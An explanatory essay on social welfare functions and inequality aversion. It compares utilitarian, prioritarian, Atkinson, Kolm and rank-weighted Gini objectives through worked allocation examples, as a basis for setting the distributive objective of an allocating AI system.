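# Choosing distributive objectives for AI from elicited inequality weights and social welfare functions

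## What a social welfare function is and why an allocating AI system needs one

In welfare economics, a social welfare function is a formula that turns a list of what each person has into one number, so that people can rank different ways of dividing things. Abram Bergson introduced the term in 1938, and economists have since used such functions to compare income distributions, taxes and health policies. Computer scientists took them up later, as software came to influence who gets loans, hospital beds and school aid. A designer who wants such software to balance the size of the total against the share of the poorest needs a basis for choosing that balance. One proposal is to ask people how much more a gain to a poor person should count than the same gain to a rich one, and to build the typical answer into the system's objective.

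Suppose an AI system has to divide some good among Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan. Allocation X gives them 1, 2, 5 and 6 units, for a total of 14. Allocation Y gives them 2, 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 11. Moving from X to Y takes 2 units each from Cleo and Dan, gives Ana 1 more, and leaves Ben's share unchanged. The other 3 units are lost, perhaps because Ana lives far away and most of the good spoils on the road. Arithmetic alone can't settle whether the move is worthwhile.

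### Choosing by the total

The obvious default is to choose X because its total is larger. Choosing by total is a position on distribution, not a neutral rule, because it counts every unit the same whoever receives it. With two people, for example, the sum ranks an allocation of 101 to one and 0 to the other above an allocation of 50 to each (Endriss, 2018, *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*).

People who use the sum often know that it ignores how welfare is distributed. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) keeps it as the objective while acknowledging that it rates a world where half the population has 1 and half has 0 as equal to a world where everybody has 0.5. The reason is partly technical, since the usual alternatives, the product and the minimum, fall to zero if even one person has zero. That is awkward for privacy methods, which work by keeping any one person's influence on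 the result small. This is a reasonable engineering reason, but it would be hard to justify the unequal outcome on that basis to the people who have nothing.

Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, find that training a standard classifier also involves a judgement about how to weigh people's benefits. The classifier learns to maximise accuracy, the share of cases it predicts correctly. Accuracy is an equally weighted sum in which each person's benefit is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Their example is a school with money to help some students pass an exit exam. It trains a model on past participants and admits the students whom the model expects the aid to help. This maximises the number of successes but doesn't consider which students get the aid or how much a pass is worth to each of them.

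### Why a consistent rule amounts to a function

Suppose the designer distrusts formulas and wants the system to choose sensibly case by case. The system must at least reach a verdict on every pair of allocations (completeness), and its verdicts must not be circular (transitivity). If it ranks X above Y and Y above Z, it must rank X above Z; otherwise its choice could depend on the order in which the options were presented. If its ranking is also continuous, meaning that a small enough change in what people have never reverses a clear verdict, a theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu shows that some function always gives the higher number to the higher-ranked option. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) states the theorem for one individual's preferences, but the same mathematics applies to ranking lists of what four people have. A system that meets these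 conditions therefore chooses as if it were maximising a social welfare function, whether or not anyone wrote one down.

That argument depends on continuity. The leximin rule compares the worst-off people in two allocations, then the second-worst-off if they tie, and so on. It is complete and transitive, yet no function represents it, as Endriss notes. This exception matters little in practice, because a system that hands out whole units up to some limit faces a finite list of allocations, and one can always number a finite list from worst to best.

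A larger restriction is that the argument covers only rules based solely on what each person ends up with, an approach economists call welfarism. This excludes queues, which depend on who came first, and rules that reward effort or honour promises. Someone who thinks such things matter can still use a welfare function, but will need to supplement it.

Studies of language models suggest that they don't follow a stable social welfare function. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models assign tasks to 12 recipients (smaller language models of unequal ability) and counted each task as welfare for whoever got it. They report that most models leaned strongly utilitarian, pursuing returns despite severe inequality. But their baselines make it hard to describe the models as maximising the total. A crude strategy of picking among the recipients with the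 best returns so far scored 122 on efficiency, while no model scored above 70, and random assignment was more equal than all 20 models. The models' allocations also changed with the circumstances, becoming more unequal under tighter limits on output length and fairer when the prompt contained threats or temptations.

Models show different leanings in other set-ups. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) reports models that put equal distribution ahead of patient benefit. These models applied the principle of autonomy when the question named the patient as decision-maker, and collective justice when it named a committee. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, found that some models behave very differently when they pick an allocation from a menu than when they produce one themselves. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, gave models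 questions about sharing a pirate treasure that 150 people had already answered. The models' answers matched the people's between 55 and 67 per cent of the time. In the three models whose reasoning they analysed, the criterion used depended more on the wording of the question than on the properties of the allocation.

These are artificial tests, and some of the models are old. Still, nobody can inspect or correct a rule that changes with the phrasing. Berdoz and Wattenhofer argue that a society would not trust a human policymaker with hidden motives, and that it has the same reason to want a clear objective in advance from an AI system that sets taxes or public spending. They propose a social welfare function as that objective.

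### Weights, symmetry and transfers

The central quantity is the inequality weight, which measures how much one more unit for one person adds to social welfare relative to one more unit for someone else. A plain sum gives everyone a weight of 1. Moving from X to Y gives Ana 1 more unit and takes a total of 4 from Cleo and Dan. Y is therefore better only if a unit for Ana counts more than four times as much as the average unit Cleo and Dan lose, so anyone who picks Y implicitly accepts a weight above 4.

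Such comparisons rest on interpersonal comparability, the assumption that we can measure one person's level or gain of wellbeing against another's. This is a strong assumption, though comparing sacks of rice is easy enough. It matters whether the numbers stand for goods or wellbeing, because a person who only wants the most total wellbeing may still send money to the poor, on the ground that a poor person gains more wellbeing from it. Giving extra weight to the wellbeing of the badly off is a further step.

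Nearly every function in this literature also respects symmetry, which means that it does not matter who receives which amount. The allocation (1, 2, 5, 6) is as good as (6, 5, 2, 1), in which Dan now has the single unit. This is easy to accept among four strangers, but a rule that depends only on amounts cannot favour a particular social group, as the planner that Rosenfeld and Xu describe may choose to do.

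A Pigou–Dalton transfer moves something from a richer person to a poorer one without losing any of it or reversing their order. If Cleo, who has 5 under X, gives one unit to Ben, who has 2, the result is (1, 3, 4, 6). The total is still 14, and the gap between the two has shrunk from 3 to 1. Under the transfer principle, such a transfer always reduces inequality. Welfare functions that satisfy the principle rank the result above X, though many survey respondents do not. The principle does not rank X against Y, because moving from X to Y loses 3 units. Comparing them requires a specific inequality weight.

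Less inequality does not always mean more welfare. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) compares a model that gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each with one that gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The first model is better if we judge only by equality, but four of the five people would do better under the second, and the fifth would lose 0.02.

The equally distributed equivalent is one way to combine the size and spread of an allocation in a single figure. It is the amount that, if everybody had it, would be as good as the actual unequal allocation. Tony Atkinson built his 1970 measure of inequality on it. Somebody who thinks 2.5 units for each of the four people would be just as good as X is willing to give up 4 of the 14 units to remove the inequality. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*,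 stresses that the figure reflects the values of a judge looking at the distribution, not the feelings of the people in it.

### From the total to the worst-off

The main views on distribution can be ordered by how fast the weight falls from the poorest person to the richest. At one end, the utilitarian view gives everyone equal weight, so only the sum counts. At the other, maximin, often linked to the philosopher John Rawls, puts all the weight on the worst-off person. X is better on the utilitarian view because its total is 14 and Y's is 11, but Y is better under maximin because the worst-off person has 2 under Y and 1 under X.

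The prioritarian view lies between them, and holds that benefits matter more the worse off the people who receive them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) formalises this by applying a function to each person's wellbeing and adding up the results. The function, such as the square root, always rises, but more and more slowly. The philosopher Derek Parfit made the view prominent in a 1991 lecture, using a case from Thomas Nagel. A family can move to the city, which gives a healthy child a wellbeing of 20 and a sick child 10, or to the suburbs, which gives them 25 and 9. Total wellbeing is higher in the suburbs, at 34 compared with 30. A prioritarian will choose the city if they give a unit of wellbeing for the sick child more than five times the weight of a unit for the healthy child.

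Parfit distinguished this from valuing equality. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody lived below them. Similarly, on the priority view, a benefit to Ana matters more because of how little she has, regardless of how much Cleo has.

The table gives the equally distributed equivalent of each allocation under four rules, ordered from low to high aversion to inequality. The two middle rules are prioritarian. One adds up square roots, and the other adds up negative reciprocals, which flatten much faster.

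| Rule | X = (1, 2, 5, 6) | Y = (2, 2, 3, 4) | X after Cleo gives Ben 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (utilitarian) | 3.50 | 2.75 | 3.50 |
| Square roots | 3.15 | 2.69 | 3.22 |
| Minus reciprocals | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.29 |
| Worst-off only (maximin) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The verdict changes from X to Y between the second and third rows, so two prioritarians can disagree about this case. In the last column, Cleo's gift to Ben makes a difference only under the rules between the sum and maximin. The sum stays the same because the gift doesn't change the total, and maximin stays the same because Ana still has 1.

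Both extremes face a standard objection. Maximizing the sum of welfare permits any amount of misery for a slightly larger total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection to absolute priority for the worst-off with a group of people who all have a serious chronic illness. One of them, Darsh, also gets tension headaches. A pill can either stop his headaches from becoming slightly worse or cure everyone else in the group. Leximin requires giving the pill to Darsh, however large the group. Maximin does too, as long as he stays the worst-off either way. Few people would accept that result, which is a good reason to look for a weight between the extremes, though choosing one is hard.

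### Form, parameter and judge

Whoever writes the objective must first decide what a person's weight depends on. It may be how much the person has, as in the functions of Atkinson and Serge-Christophe Kolm, or the person's rank, as in those of Amartya Sen and of David Donaldson and John Weymark. Suppose that in X Ana's amount rises from 1 to 3. Ben still has 2, but he is now the poorest of the four. His weight goes up if it depends on rank and stays the same if it depends on the amount.

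The parameter sets how fast the weight falls. The two middle rows of the table come from the same family of functions and differ only in this number. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), on generative AI tools, covers the whole range with one parameter, where 0 gives the sum of everyone's benefits, 1 gives the product, and infinity gives maximin.

One level of inequality aversion may not suit every situation. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, consider one ventilator and two patients. Suppose the ventilator multiplies a patient's chance of survival by 1.5, and the chances without it are 0.2 and 0.6. Giving it to the sicker patient yields chances of 0.3 and 0.6, while giving it to the healthier one yields 0.2 and 0.9, which saves more lives on average but leaves the sicker patient worse off. Hospitals in normal times tend to treat the sickest first, while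 New York's 2015 guidelines for an influenza pandemic made saving the most lives the primary goal. To match that pattern, Echenique and colleagues build functions whose aversion to inequality rises with overall welfare. Practice sometimes runs the other way, and they also work out the case where aversion rises as welfare falls, pointing to governments that protected vulnerable students when a crisis hit education budgets.

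The last question is whose judgement sets the number. Creedy writes of an independent judge, and Rosenfeld and Xu of a social planner, but neither is a real person one could consult. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) shows how to infer a function from a policymaker's past decisions, which reproduces that policymaker's values, good or bad. Members of the public could instead answer questions about allocations like X and Y, but their answers will differ, and the system's objective needs a single number.

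## Atkinson and Kolm: weights that depend on how much a person has

Economists who describe aversion to inequality with a single number usually start from a function that Atkinson set out in 1970. Creedy and Subramanian (2022) retrace his reasoning in *Exploring A New Class of Inequality Measures and Associated Value Judgements*. Atkinson imagined an independent judge who decides how much each income in a list contributes to the value of the whole and adds up the contributions. The contributions express the judge's own values, so two judges can disagree about the same list.

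Atkinson required that the contribution not fall as income rises, and that each further unit of income add less than the one before. Together these conditions make the function satisfy the transfer principle. Many curves meet both conditions, so Atkinson narrowed the choice by borrowing a family of curves from then-recent work on risk aversion. In this family, an income of x contributes x^(1−ε)/(1−ε), or the logarithm of x when ε is 1, where ε is the inequality aversion parameter.

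### Atkinson's weights

The inequality weight is the slope of this curve, which is how much one more unit adds. Differentiating x^(1−ε)/(1−ε) gives x^(−ε). When ε is 0, every weight is 1 and only the total counts. When ε is 1, the weight is 1/x. In X, Ana has 1, Ben 2, Cleo 5 and Dan 6, so a small gain for Ana counts twice as much as the same gain for Ben, five times as much as for Cleo and six times as much as for Dan. When ε is 2, those ratios become 4, 25 and 36.

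A sum of contributions has no natural unit, and at ε = 2 it is even negative. The equally distributed equivalent turns it back into the units in which people hold the good:

E = (mean of x^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)), or the geometric mean when ε = 1

For X at ε = 2, the amounts raised to the power −1 are 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.167. Their mean is 0.467, and raising that to the power −1 gives 2.14, the same figure we got earlier by adding up negative reciprocals. The geometric mean of four amounts is the fourth root of their product, which for X is the fourth root of 60, or 2.78.

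| ε | Ana's weight relative to Cleo's in X | Equivalent of X | Equivalent of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.50 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.78 | 2.63 |
| 1.25 | 7.5 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| 2 | 25 | 2.14 | 2.53 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 1.39 | 2.31 |

The ranking of X and Y flips at an ε of about 1.25. If Atkinson's function describes a person's view, choosing X implies an ε below that value and choosing Y implies one above it.

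X still wins at ε = 1, even though Ana's weight in X is five times Cleo's and six times Dan's. Those weights hold only for very small changes. As Ana goes from 1 unit to 2, her weight halves, while Cleo's and Dan's weights rise as they lose units. Over the whole move from X to Y, Ana's extra unit counts only about three times as much as the average unit Cleo and Dan lose, and Y wins only if it counts more than four times as much. That ratio reaches 4 at ε = 1.25 and is about 9 at ε = 2. At ε = 1, Y would lose even if its 11 units were shared equally, because each person would have 2.75, which is less than X's equally distributed equivalent of 2.78.

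Atkinson's index of inequality is 1 minus the equivalent divided by the mean. At ε = 1 it is 0.20 for X and 0.04 for Y, so this judge would give up a fifth of X's 14 units to have the rest in equal shares. The index is higher for X at every ε above 0, so a system that minimised it would choose Y at all of these values, including those at which the judge prefers X. A designer needs to use the equivalent as the objective instead. It equals the mean multiplied by 1 minus the index, so it falls when the total shrinks as well as when inequality grows.

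Atkinson knew that a value of ε such as 2 conveys little on its own, so he suggested imagining a transfer in which part of the amount is lost and asking how large a loss the judge would accept. Economists call this the leaky bucket. For a small transfer from Cleo, who has 5, to Ana, who has 1, a judge with ε = 0.5 accepts a loss of up to 55 per cent. The limit is 80 per cent at ε = 1 and 96 per cent at ε = 2. Someone who picks 2 because it sounds moderate probably doesn't intend to accept a 96 per cent loss.

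The same gap also matters more among the poor than among the rich. Suppose that, starting from X, Ben gives Ana a quarter of a unit and Cleo gives Dan a quarter. Both pairs start 1 unit apart, and Ben's gift narrows one gap by as much as Cleo's widens the other. The equivalent still rises at every ε above 0, for example from 2.78 to 2.84 at ε = 1. Economists call this property transfer sensitivity and often count it as a merit. Subramanian (2025), in *Some Considerations Relating to the Measurement and Mitigation of Inequality*, doubts that it is always a merit, because half of the exchange can consist of taxing a rich person to benefit the richest, as with Cleo and Dan.

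### Kolm's weights

Kolm published on the same general approach in 1969, a year before Atkinson's paper. In 1976 he argued for weights that depend on the gaps between people's amounts instead of the ratios. In his function an amount x contributes 1 − e^(−κx), where κ is the Kolm parameter, and the weight is proportional to e^(−κx), so it falls as x rises.

When κ is 0.5, the weight falls by a factor of 1.65 with each extra unit. In X, Ben has 1 unit more than Ana and Dan has 1 unit more than Cleo, so Ana's weight is 1.65 times Ben's and Cleo's is 1.65 times Dan's. With Atkinson's function at ε = 1, these ratios are 2 and 1.2, because Ben has twice as much as Ana but Dan has only a fifth more than Cleo.

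The equally distributed equivalent is now:

K = −(1/κ) ln(mean of e^(−κx))

For X at κ = 0.5, the four exponentials are 0.607, 0.368, 0.082 and 0.050. Their mean is 0.277, the logarithm of that is −1.285, and dividing by −0.5 gives 2.57. The same steps give 2.59 for Y, so Y ranks slightly higher. X ranks higher at any κ below about 0.48. As κ approaches 0, the equivalent approaches the mean, and as κ grows, it approaches what the worst-off person has. Atkinson's family has the same two extremes.

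The functions differ most sharply when somebody has nothing. Atkinson's equivalent is then 0 at any ε of 1 or more, so (0, 2, 5, 6) scores no better than (0, 0, 0, 1). An allocating system that cannot reach everyone would have no basis for choosing among its options. Kolm's equivalent of (0, 2, 5, 6) is 1.96 at κ = 0.5, and the formula also accepts negative amounts such as debts.

### Ratios against gaps

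Doubling every amount leaves Atkinson's ranking unchanged. At ε = 1, the equivalents also double, to 5.57 for X and 5.26 for Y. Kolm's ranking stays the same when everyone gets the same additional amount. If each person gets 2 more units, Kolm's equivalents at κ = 0.5 rise by 2, to 4.57 for X and 4.59 for Y.

Atkinson's ranking, unlike Kolm's, can change when everyone gains the same amount. A judge with ε = 2 ranks Y above X. If all four people get 2 more units, the order reverses, with 4.70 for (3, 4, 7, 8) against 4.62 for (4, 4, 5, 6), because Ana's share is no longer so small relative to Cleo's. Kolm's ranking can change when the unit of measurement does. Suppose the software starts to count in crates of 2 units, so that X becomes (0.5, 1, 2.5, 3) and Y becomes (1, 1, 1.5, 2), but κ stays at 0.5. X now ranks above Y, by 1.49 to 1.33, although nobody's share has changed. The programmer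 would have to double κ to keep the old ranking, whereas Atkinson's ε has no unit and needs no correction.

When welfare is a sum of contributions, either kind of invariance fixes the shape of the curve. Moyes (2009), in *Mesurer les inégalités économiques*, credits the two results to Kolm, Atkinson and Udo Ebert. If multiplying all amounts by the same factor must leave every trade-off unchanged, the weight at 1 unit relative to the weight at 5 must equal the weight at 2 relative to the weight at 10, and likewise for every other pair and factor. Only powers of x meet this condition. If adding the same amount to everyone must leave every trade-off unchanged, the weight at 1 relative to 5 must equal the weight at 11 relative to 15, and only exponentials meet that condition.

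Kolm thought the choice between ratios and gaps was a moral one, because it bears on who should get the gains from growth. Suppose the four people who have X receive 14 more units in total. If ratios matter, inequality stays the same when everyone's amount doubles, which gives Ana 1 more unit and Dan 6 more. If gaps matter, it stays the same when each person gets 3.5 more, which results in (4.5, 5.5, 8.5, 9.5). Moving from that allocation to the doubled one, (2, 4, 10, 12), means taking from Ana and Ben and giving to Cleo and Dan. Anyone who accepts the gap view and the transfer principle must therefore conclude that equal percentage rises increase inequality. Moyes traces Kolm's 1976 proposal to this observation.

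Kolm called ratio measures "rightist", gap measures "leftist", and those in between "centrist". A centrist measure rises when all incomes grow by the same percentage and falls when they all grow by the same sum. In Developing Economics' *unequal inequalities revisited* (2017), the economist Joshua Greenstein shows that the choice of measure can reverse the measured trend. The Gini coefficient, a ratio measure, shows a slight downward trend in inequality among the world's people between 1988 and 2008, while a centrist index applied to the same data shows a rise. *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare* reports that most researchers nevertheless stick to ratio measures. Greenstein complains that economists rarely defend this convention, although it contains a judgement about how to share out growth.

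Both views have awkward cases, and Subramanian (2014) collects several in *Dividing a cake (or) Distributional values in the measurement of economic inequality*. On the ratio view, inequality falls greatly when two people go from (1, 100) to (2, 105), even though the richer person gets 5 of the 6 new units. On the gap view, inequality doesn't change when two people go from (1 million, 2 million) to (0, 1 million), even though one of them is left with nothing.

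He also argues that the gap view leads to absurdity. It treats (0, 1) and (99, 100) as equally unequal, but (99, 100) is almost the same as (100, 100), which is perfect equality, while in (0, 1) one person has everything. This argument is weaker than the case of the millionaires, because someone who cares about gaps can reply that having everything isn't much of an advantage when there is only 1 unit to divide.

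There are also intermediate functions, such as one Creedy and Subramanian mention that adds a constant to every amount before applying Atkinson's formula. With a constant of 2 and ε = 2, it gives the calculation above in which X overtook Y. Atkinson reopened the matter late in his career. In *On analyzing the world distribution of income*, Atkinson and Brandolini (2010) argued that looking at the whole world should lead economists to re-examine the key concepts of the approach, and they built a new measure that combines several ways of measuring inequality.

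The kind of quantity being measured helps a software designer choose between the two functions. Money and food favour Atkinson's, because they have a true zero and their units change whenever someone switches currency or package size. Kolm's is safer for test scores if the scale's zero is arbitrary, because doubling such a score means little. Deciding what the amounts should measure is a separate problem, which arises when the designer writes the objective.

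### The axioms behind the power mean

Computer scientists write Atkinson's function as a power mean, (mean of x^p)^(1/p), where p = 1 − ε. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) derives it from axioms, most of them long established in welfare economics.

Monotonicity requires welfare to rise when somebody gains and nobody loses. This excludes objectives that measure only inequality, since they would improve if Dan threw away one of his units. Symmetry rules out giving particular people extra weight, though Cousins lets a group count in proportion to its size. Continuity rules out leximin.

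Separability, which Cousins calls independence of unconcerned agents, requires that people who get the same under both options have no influence on the choice between them. Ben has 2 units in both X and Y, so the choice between X and Y must stay the same if he instead has 0.1 in both, or 600 in both. This rules out weights that depend on rank, because Ben's amount affects other people's ranks.

Scale invariance (the doubling test) rules out both Kolm's function and thresholds. Suppose people need 2 units to survive, and a designer gives each person's first 2 units a weight of 5 and every later unit a weight of 1. Many people would find that sensible for food, but the resulting ranking of distributions can change when all the amounts double, because the threshold stays at 2 units.

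A welfare function that satisfies monotonicity, symmetry, continuity and separability must rank allocations by a sum of individual contributions. Scale invariance then requires the contributions to be powers or logarithms of the amounts people have. Cousins uses this result, calling it the Debreu–Gorman theorem, and adds two axioms that fix the units: doubling every amount must double welfare, and welfare must be 1 if everyone has 1. Only power means satisfy all of these axioms. The transfer principle limits their exponent p to 1 or less, which is equivalent to ε ≥ 0.

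The family includes three familiar objectives. With p = 1, it ranks allocations by the sum of utilities. With p = 0, it is the geometric mean, which gives the same ranking as the product of everyone's utilities, or Nash welfare. That product is 60 for X and 48 for Y, so X ranks higher. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches maximin. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning (2024)* treats the sum and maximin as valid limiting cases that reward redistribution only weakly. Cleo's gift to Ben, for example, left both unchanged.

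The axioms greatly reduce what a designer has to learn. Pardeshi and colleagues, who infer a policymaker's welfare function from past decisions, use the axioms to justify searching only among power means. They then have to learn one exponent, plus a weight for each individual if the weights are unknown, instead of an arbitrary function.

Cousins's conclusion that the power mean is "effectively the only reasonable family" is too strong, because it depends on accepting both scale invariance and separability. Kolm's function satisfies all the established axioms except scale invariance, and the usual rank-based functions satisfy all except separability. When the amounts are harms, such as a model's error rates for different groups, the transfer principle is reversed and p must be at least 1, so that the largest errors weigh most. Cousins shows that minimising such a measure is not in general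 equivalent to maximising a welfare function of accuracy, so a designer can't simply switch the sign.

### Where separability looks wrong

Wei (2025), in *Measure of Morality*, compares the allocations (10, 10, 10, 1) and (10, 1, 1, 1). Equalising the second would mean moving about half of the total, compared with about a fifth for the first. Yet Wei finds something especially bad in the first, where one person bears all the disadvantage while everybody else lives well.

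Atkinson's index can accommodate part of this reaction. It rates (10, 1, 1, 1) as more unequal than (10, 10, 10, 1) when ε is below 2, ties them at 2, and reverses the ranking above 2. But no value of ε can express the view that being the only one left behind is worse than being one of several.

Suppose Ana has 1 unit and Ben has 10, and the system can change this to 2 and 5, losing 4 units in total. At ε = 1 the judge is indifferent, because 1 × 10 equals 2 × 5. Now suppose Cleo and Dan have 10 each. Ana is the only poor person among the four, and someone who shares Wei's reaction would want to help her. If Cleo and Dan have 1 each instead, most of the group is as poor as Ana, and the same person might think the loss too great. Under separability, the judge must give the same answer in both cases, because the system's choice doesn't affect what Cleo and Dan have.

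A prioritarian will reply that Ana's 1 unit feeds her no better in the second case. This seems right for food but is less convincing for goods whose value depends on what others have. If every child in a class but one has a laptop, the teacher will set homework that needs a laptop, and the last child is worse off than if nobody had one. The prioritarian can answer that the amounts should measure the child's education, which already reflects the damage. That defence works only if the system can observe education, and it may know only who received a laptop. Even if it can, people who believe that Ana's position relative to the others matters in itself have to give up separability, as Sen's function does by weighting people according to their rank.

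## Sen and Donaldson–Weymark: weights that depend on rank

Sen built his welfare function on the Gini coefficient, the most widely used measure of inequality. It goes back to an index of dispersion that Corrado Gini published in 1912. For X = (1, 2, 5, 6), comparing each of the four people with all four, themselves included, gives 16 gaps that average 2.25 units. Half of that average, divided by the mean of 3.5, gives a Gini coefficient G of 0.32. For Y = (2, 2, 3, 4), G is 0.16. G is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything.

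In 1973 Sen suggested thinking of the poorer person in each comparison as suffering "some depression" in proportion to the gap. G is then the sum of these depressions divided by total income, an interpretation that Stark (2025) takes up in *On a Transformation of the Gini Coefficient*. Sen's welfare function, set out in a 1976 paper on real national income and elsewhere, multiplies the mean by 1 − G. X scores 3.5 × 0.679 = 2.375, slightly higher than Y, which scores 2.75 × 0.841 = 2.3125. If everyone has the same amount, the score is that amount, so it is an equally distributed equivalent. At least one AI benchmark uses 1 − G in its scores, but that factor alone would favour Y because it ignores the total.

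### Why the weights are odd numbers

Sen also derived the function in a way that shows its weights. As Creedy and Subramanian explain, he gave every pair of people the income of the poorer one and averaged over all pairs. Suppose we draw two names at random from the four, and the same name can come up twice. Of the 16 possible draws, 7 include Ana and are given her income, because she is the poorest. Another 5 are given Ben's income, 3 are given Cleo's, and only the draw that picks Dan twice is given his. The average for X is (7 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 3 × 5 + 1 × 6)/16, which is again 2.375.

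Sen's function is therefore a weighted sum with weights of 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16 from poorest to richest. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (Nebel 2020) gives the general rule. For n people, the weights are the first n odd numbers, starting with 1 for the richest, divided by n². They depend only on rank, so they stay the same in the move from X to Y, which changes nobody's rank. Ana's weight is 7/16, and Cleo's and Dan's average 2/16. A unit for Ana counts 3.5 times as much as the average unit they lose, slightly less than the 4 that Y needs.

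Some texts use the plain reverse ranks, here 4, 3, 2 and 1 out of 10. Creedy and Subramanian start from these and note that the difference from the odd-number weights vanishes in large groups. In small groups it matters. With reverse ranks, X scores 2.6, but if a second group of four with the same amounts joins the first, the eight together score 2.5, although the distribution is the same. The odd-number weights give 2.375 both times.

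The richest person's weight is small but positive, so any rise in the top income raises welfare however much inequality it adds, which worries Stark. Stark's alternative for two people subtracts a penalty for the poorer person's stress from total income. When the weight on stress exceeds two-thirds, a gain for the richer person lowers welfare, which violates monotonicity. A system with this objective would leave a unit in the warehouse rather than give it to Dan, and few people would want that for food or medicine.

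### The Donaldson–Weymark parameter

Sen's function has no number to adjust. Donaldson and Weymark (1980) supplied one in *A single-parameter generalization of the Gini indices of inequality*, and extended the idea to continuous distributions in 1983. With people ordered from poorest to richest, person i of n has the weight

((n − i + 1)/n)^δ − ((n − i)/n)^δ

where δ is the extended Gini parameter. The formula is easier to follow if we build up an allocation in layers, as Buchak (2017) does in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*. In X, everybody has at least 1 unit. Three of the four have 1 more, two have another 3 on top of that, and Dan alone has a last unit. Each layer counts for its height times the share of people who reach it, raised to the power δ. X therefore scores

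1 + (3/4)^δ + 3 × (1/2)^δ + (1/4)^δ

If Ben alone gains a little, the layer that three people share grows and the layer that two people share shrinks, so Ben's weight is (3/4)^δ − (1/2)^δ. At δ = 1 the score is the mean, and at δ = 2 it is Sen's function. As δ grows, the weight on every layer that somebody lacks falls toward zero, so the score approaches what the worst-off person has.

At δ = 3 the weights are 37/64, 19/64, 7/64 and 1/64. X scores 1.81 and Y scores 2.14, so Y now ranks above X. For any δ, Y scores 2 + (1/2)^δ + (1/4)^δ, and the two allocations tie when (3/4)^δ + 2 × (1/2)^δ = 1, at δ ≈ 2.13.

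| δ | Ana's weight relative to Cleo's | Equivalent of X | Equivalent of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.50 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.38 | 2.31 |
| 2.13 | 2.6 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 1.81 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 25 | 1.33 | 2.03 |

With Atkinson's function, Ana's weight in X had to be 7.5 times Cleo's for Y to be preferred. With rank-dependent weights, 2.6 times is enough, because Ana's weight doesn't shrink as she gains and Dan's losses hardly count.

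Creedy and Subramanian report a 1989 result by Pietro Muliere and Marco Scarsini that explains whole values of δ by extending Sen's pairs to larger groups: δ people are drawn at random, and what the poorest of them has is averaged over all possible draws. With three draws there are 64 possibilities, and 37 of them include Ana. For large populations, Araar and Duclos (2001), in *An Atkinson-Gini Family of Social Evaluation Functions*, write the weight as δ(1 − p)^(δ−1), where p is the share of people who are poorer. A unit for the poorest person then counts 2^(δ−1) times as much as a unit for the person in the middle, or twice as much at δ = 2 and four times as much at δ = 3.

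The traditional choice is δ = 2, and Wei (2026) gives a mathematical argument for it in *A Proof for Generalized Egalitarianism*. The argument uses Lorenz curves, which show what share of the total the poorest tenth, half or any other fraction of people hold. The poorest half hold 21 per cent in X and 36 per cent in Y. We can blend two curves vertically, by averaging the shares that a given fraction of people hold, or horizontally, by averaging the fractions of people who together hold a given share. Wei proves that a continuous ranking of Lorenz curves must be the ranking by the Gini coefficient if it never prefers a curve to one that lies above it, is not indifferent among all curves, and ranks two curves the same way after both are blended with the same third curve in either direction. Requiring this only for vertical blending also allows other rank weights, including some that grow without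 limit towards the poorest.

This is a weaker case for δ = 2 than it looks. Lorenz curves show shares but not the total, so Wei's ranking always puts Y above X and can't determine how much of the total to give up for equality. It is also hard to see a moral reason to require that a ranking stay the same under horizontal blending.

### An unaffected third person

Suppose δ is 2, and a system must either give Ana and Ben 4 units each or give Ana 3 and Ben 6. Cleo, the only other person in the group, gets the same either way. If Cleo has 0, the equal split scores higher, 1.78 to 1.67. If Cleo has 10, the unequal split scores higher, 4.78 to 4.67.

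The weights for three people, from poorest to richest, are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. When Cleo is the poorest, Ana and Ben have the last two weights, and a unit for Ana counts three times as much as a unit for Ben. When Cleo is the richest, they have the first two, and Ana's unit counts only 1.67 times as much as Ben's. Going from (4, 4) to (3, 6) takes 1 unit from Ana and gives Ben 2, so it is worthwhile only if that ratio is below 2, as it is when Cleo is the richest. Atkinson's function ranks (3, 6) higher when ε is below 2 and (4, 4) higher when ε is above 2, whatever Cleo has.

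The same thing can happen with X and Y, where Ben is the unaffected person. At δ = 3 the system chooses Y, but if Ben has 600 units in both allocations instead of 2, it chooses X, because Cleo and Dan each move down a rank and their losses count for more.

People who call this a fault can repeat the prioritarian's point that Ana's need doesn't depend on what the others have. They can also object on practical grounds that somebody has to decide who belongs to the group. If Ana and Cleo are patients, the verdict may depend on whether the group is their ward, their hospital or the whole country. The system also needs data on people its decision doesn't affect.

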